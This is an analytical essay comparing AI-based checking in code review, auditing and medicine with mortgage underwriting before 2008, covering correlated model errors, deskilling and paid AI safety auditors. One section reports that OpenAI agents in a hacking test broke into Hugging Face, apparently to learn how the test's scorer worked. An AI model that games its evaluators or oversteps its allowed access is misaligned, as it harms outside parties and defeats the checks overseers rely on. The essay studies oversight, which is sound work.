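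A mortgage lender could sell its bad loans, but this company's faulty code stays in its own product, so the company has to repair it and may lose the customer. In the soft-information model, it resembles a lender that keeps every loan and therefore has good reason to check. The decline in human review is thus weak evidence of moral hazard. Managers may have judged AI reviews a fair substitute, or they may have been watching a target metric that didn't measure review.

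He and colleagues found little sign of damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Privately securitized prime loans also looked about as good as similar loans outside private securities in 2005 and 2006, so a lack of early failures is only mildly reassuring.

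Open-source projects are closer to the mortgage case, because their licenses usually disclaim liability and users bear the harm from bugs. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests written with AI. Of those that were merged, 79% had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got these changes approved faster than core members did, and with less scrutiny. When people worked without AI, these newcomers waited longer. Some projects may have had no second person to review changes, but newcomers' changes most need a second look.

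### What a customer can see

Investors in subprime securities saw credit scores rise while lenders asked for less proof of income. Software reviews show a similar gap between an easily reported figure and the work behind it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from the start of 2024. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use continued to get a formal human review, while human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull requests.

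A customer who asked what share of changes a person reviews would have been given the same reassuring figure throughout. A lower comment rate doesn't prove that reviewers read less carefully, since cleaner or wordier code would also attract fewer comments per line. But a customer can't tell a careful approval without comments from a careless one, just as loan buyers couldn't tell how carefully a loan officer had questioned a borrower.

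The study also found that people were less likely to review AI-written pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted their figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Contributors the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many coding agents at once, had the lowest review rate, below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before anyone used such agents, so people whose work got little review may have been the quickest to adopt them.

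### Passing the test without doing the work

A public target gives people a reason to game it, as the "Zippy Cheats & Tricks" memo recommended doing with Chase's underwriting software. Researchers studying developers who adopted AI tested for this in four ways and found little sign of it. Output rose when each developer began using AI, and hardly at all when the target was announced. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas developers trying to inflate the count would have split their work into smaller ones. The extra pull requests were not mostly routine chores, and longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain.

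Those tests concern the productivity target, not the AI reviewers. An AI reviewer is harder to game than Zippy in one respect, because it reads the code itself rather than a figure that a broker typed in. But a developer can often resubmit a change until the AI reviewer approves it, just as a broker could resubmit an application with a higher income. A person who saw the fifth version might ask why it had been resubmitted so many times.

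AI systems can also try to game a check themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. This is the clearest evidence that an automated check can invite gaming, but it comes from a test designed to elicit hacking. An AI system that reviews insurance claims or invoices may never face such an opponent.

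### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 language models on one set of test questions, 71 on another and 20 on a task involving resumes. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models made more similar errors.

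Buying from two suppliers doesn't always protect a customer from shared errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, about 22% of the total. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct connection between the two.

The same problem appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed about a third of the time. The best model was right on 90.5% of the questions, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

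The formula for the probability that two bonds both default also gives the probability that two checkers both miss a fault. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the figure is 5.5% (10% × 10% + 0.5 × 10% × 90%). A company that has AI write its code and a related AI review it could be close to the correlated case. Human underwriters can share a prejudice too, but Freddie Mac's disagreed often enough with the worksheet, and probably with one another, that their errors would have partly offset each other.

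These exam questions show that models share weaknesses, but not how often those shared weaknesses let real faults through. The evidence for this condition is still better than anything investors had in 2005 about how mortgage pools would fail together, because researchers can ask every model the same question.

### Harm to people outside the firm

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's disclosure led to a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California then sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state has yet to prove that number.

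These incidents show that weak oversight at an AI company can hurt outsiders, but OpenAI's agents were not replacing human checkers. There is much less evidence that outsiders have lost money because a firm replaced its checkers with AI. The software company's customers are the obvious group to examine, but He and colleagues didn't have the outage and defect records that would show whether those customers were harmed.

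The law on AI developers shows how little of an outsider's loss the firm might have to bear. Illinois passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 to cover what it calls catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which an AI model helps cause more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act gives victims no right to sue under it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

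Suppose a $5 million safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $10 million of damage a year on average, so it would be worth its cost to society as a whole. But if an accident led to one $3 million fine, the measure would save the developer only $30,000 a year in expected fines. Lawsuits under other laws and lost customers would also give the developer reasons to act, and these may matter much more than the fines. The oversight externality is the part of the expected damage that fines, lawsuits and lost customers don't cover.

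### Audits that AI developers pay for

Securitizers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. AI developers will choose and pay the auditors who check their safety measures, so audits under the Illinois act and the White House accord of September 2026 are open to the same suspicion of bias. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

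| | Mortgage ratings before 2008 | Illinois audits from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the checker | The securitizer | The developer | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | In effect, since the seller could drop an agency | No | The accord sets no rule on conflicts |
| Standard | The agency's own criteria | Mainly the developer's published safety framework | Companies will work out standards together |
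| Who sees the full findings | The agency and the seller | The auditor and the developer | The company and its board committee |

Fees that depend on the result drive ratings inflation in the model by Bolton and colleagues. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developers to pay auditors this way, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also publish the audit report within 30 days, with redactions, so it can't quietly drop an unfavorable one.

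But the developer still decides whom to hire the following year. If an audit pays $2 million a year and an auditor expects to keep a satisfied client for five years, a harsh first report puts $8 million of future fees at risk. A rating agency that lost one deal could hope for hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies are large enough to need these audits, so an auditor with two or three clients has more to fear from losing one.

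The audit standard also resembles the one used for mortgages. Clayton's reviewers checked loans against the seller's own guidelines, so a loan could pass even if those guidelines were weak. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has written, published and followed a safety framework, as one section of the act requires. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. A clean report might therefore show only that the developer followed its framework, even if the framework was weak.

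The full findings may not reach many people either. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Illinois officials get a redacted report, and DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the rest. Clayton's clients saw its full findings but investors never saw them, so a redacted report is an improvement.

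It is also unclear who could do the work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the act sets up no license, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Large accounting firms know how to audit but lack expertise in advanced AI models, while specialist AI labs have that expertise but often have research ties to the developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. All three run firms that sell AI assurance and would gain from rules that keep amateurs out, though their objections may still be valid.

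DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organizations that audit AI developers. A license could have the same effect as the federal recognition that gave DBRS's old ratings new influence on bond prices. If companies or insurers then began to require a licensed auditor's approval, a clean report could become valuable whether or not it was informative.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI had already signed up four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, it promised them access to unfinished models, source code, training data and its own researchers. That is far more access than the rating agencies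 had, since they saw rows of loan data and made only limited checks on the lenders.

The evaluators have different roles. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help to analyze and debug models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Accountants would call Goodfire's work a non-audit service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes limits on such services, a published register of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for people moving between an auditor and a company it audits. It also notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it.

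### Whether people forget how to check

Mortgage records contain good evidence that lenders' effort varied, but almost none that underwriters lost their skill. Medicine offers a better test of skill loss, because some hospitals record how well doctors perform with and without AI. A standard measure of quality in colonoscopy is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

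The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declined after they had used AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

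Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as in the first phase.

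The two studies conflict less than they seem. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a plausible range from 11% to 47%. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise. A fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both, allowing for their different measures. We might also expect the less experienced Norwegian doctors to have improved between the first phase and the last, which were about 17 months apart on average. They showed no clear improvement when working without the software, but Pedersen and colleagues had no group of trainees who never used it, so they can't say whether it held anyone back.

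By contrast, a Polish study of six doctors found that those who trained with computer-aided detection software did better in their later examinations than those who trained without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The group was so small that one talented trainee could have changed the result.

Lost skill would be harder for firms to reverse than reduced effort. A lender that had stopped checking could start again within weeks if bad loans became more expensive, but a firm whose checkers had forgotten how, or had never learned, would have to train people first. The evidence so far doesn't show whether this problem is serious or small.

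### Differences that favor AI

A firm can keep a complete record of an AI check by saving the input, the model version and the output, whereas a loan officer's telephone call to an employer left little trace. Someone can later rerun the check, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes. Judge Jagot used this method to trace the AAA rating the councils had relied on to one wrong figure. Few people who lost money on mortgages could trace a loan approval to an underwriter's mistake in the same way.

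Records help only the people who can see them, and investors could not see Clayton's loan review records. AI suppliers also retire old models, which can make past checks impossible to rerun and leave them not much better as evidence than a telephone call.

A firm that uses AI also often bears the loss when a check fails. A hospital, for example, generally remains responsible for a patient whose cancer its software missed. In the example of the $1,000 check on mortgage applicants, such a firm is like a lender that keeps all of its loans, so the check is still worth $6,000 to it. This should make AI checking safer than subprime lending, but keeping the liability protects much less against a shared mistake than against carelessness. Banks that kept their own CDOs had every reason to be careful, yet several of them lost tens of billions of dollars because they trusted the wrong model.

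Firms usually don't resell AI-checked work through a chain of buyers either, and they don't borrow overnight against work such as reviewed code. A faulty AI check will therefore usually hurt the firm and its customers without starting a run. The exception would be AI checks within finance, where firms still resell loans and borrow overnight against securities.

### The case for replacing the human checker

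People who expect AI to do better can cite the mortgage evidence. Freddie Mac's underwriters predicted delinquency no better than chance, while a one-page form did well. If the human check is that poor, a firm that drops it saves money and loses nothing else. The software company's reviewers may not have been much better. Even before its target, humans approved about half of its pull requests without comment and did not review another 11%.

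AI can also check every item, whereas Clayton's clients usually paid for a review of only a sample. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) says that its new software analyzes every transaction in selected areas of an audit and leaves its staff to investigate the unusual ones. Suppose a company has a million transactions, of which 20 are fraudulent. An auditor who examines 500 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a fraudulent one. Software that examines all of them and detects 30% of the frauds would find six.

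Auditors do better than this in practice because they aim their samples at the riskiest entries. If the software also flags one honest transaction in a thousand, the staff will have to work through about 1,000 false alarms to find the six frauds. Like the software company's reviewers, they will have more to look at than they can read carefully.

In medicine, the evidence for AI comes from randomized trials. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors who use AI consistently find more adenomas and miss fewer, especially very small ones. They also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may expose patients to unnecessary procedures without preventing cancer. Nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas reduces deaths, and a check can look better because it finds more of what is easy to count.

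The best way to settle the argument is to give AI and people the same cases and wait for the outcomes, as Freddie Mac did. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that KPMG has taken a first step by running an AI-driven audit of a UK-listed company alongside a conventional one. A single comparison can show whether the two methods lead to the same questions, but not which is better at finding fraud, since most companies have no fraud to find. Like Freddie Mac, KPMG is also not a neutral judge.

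Auditing is also the activity that most resembles credit rating. The audited company pays, investors rely on the result, and they can't see how hard the auditors looked. A good average record in auditing wouldn't fully reassure investors, because it may come entirely from good years, as the record of Freddie Mac's scorecard did. A firm could protect itself by sending a random few percent of cases to people who don't see the AI's answer. Comparing their answers with the AI's would show whether the AI was getting worse, and the work would keep them in practice.
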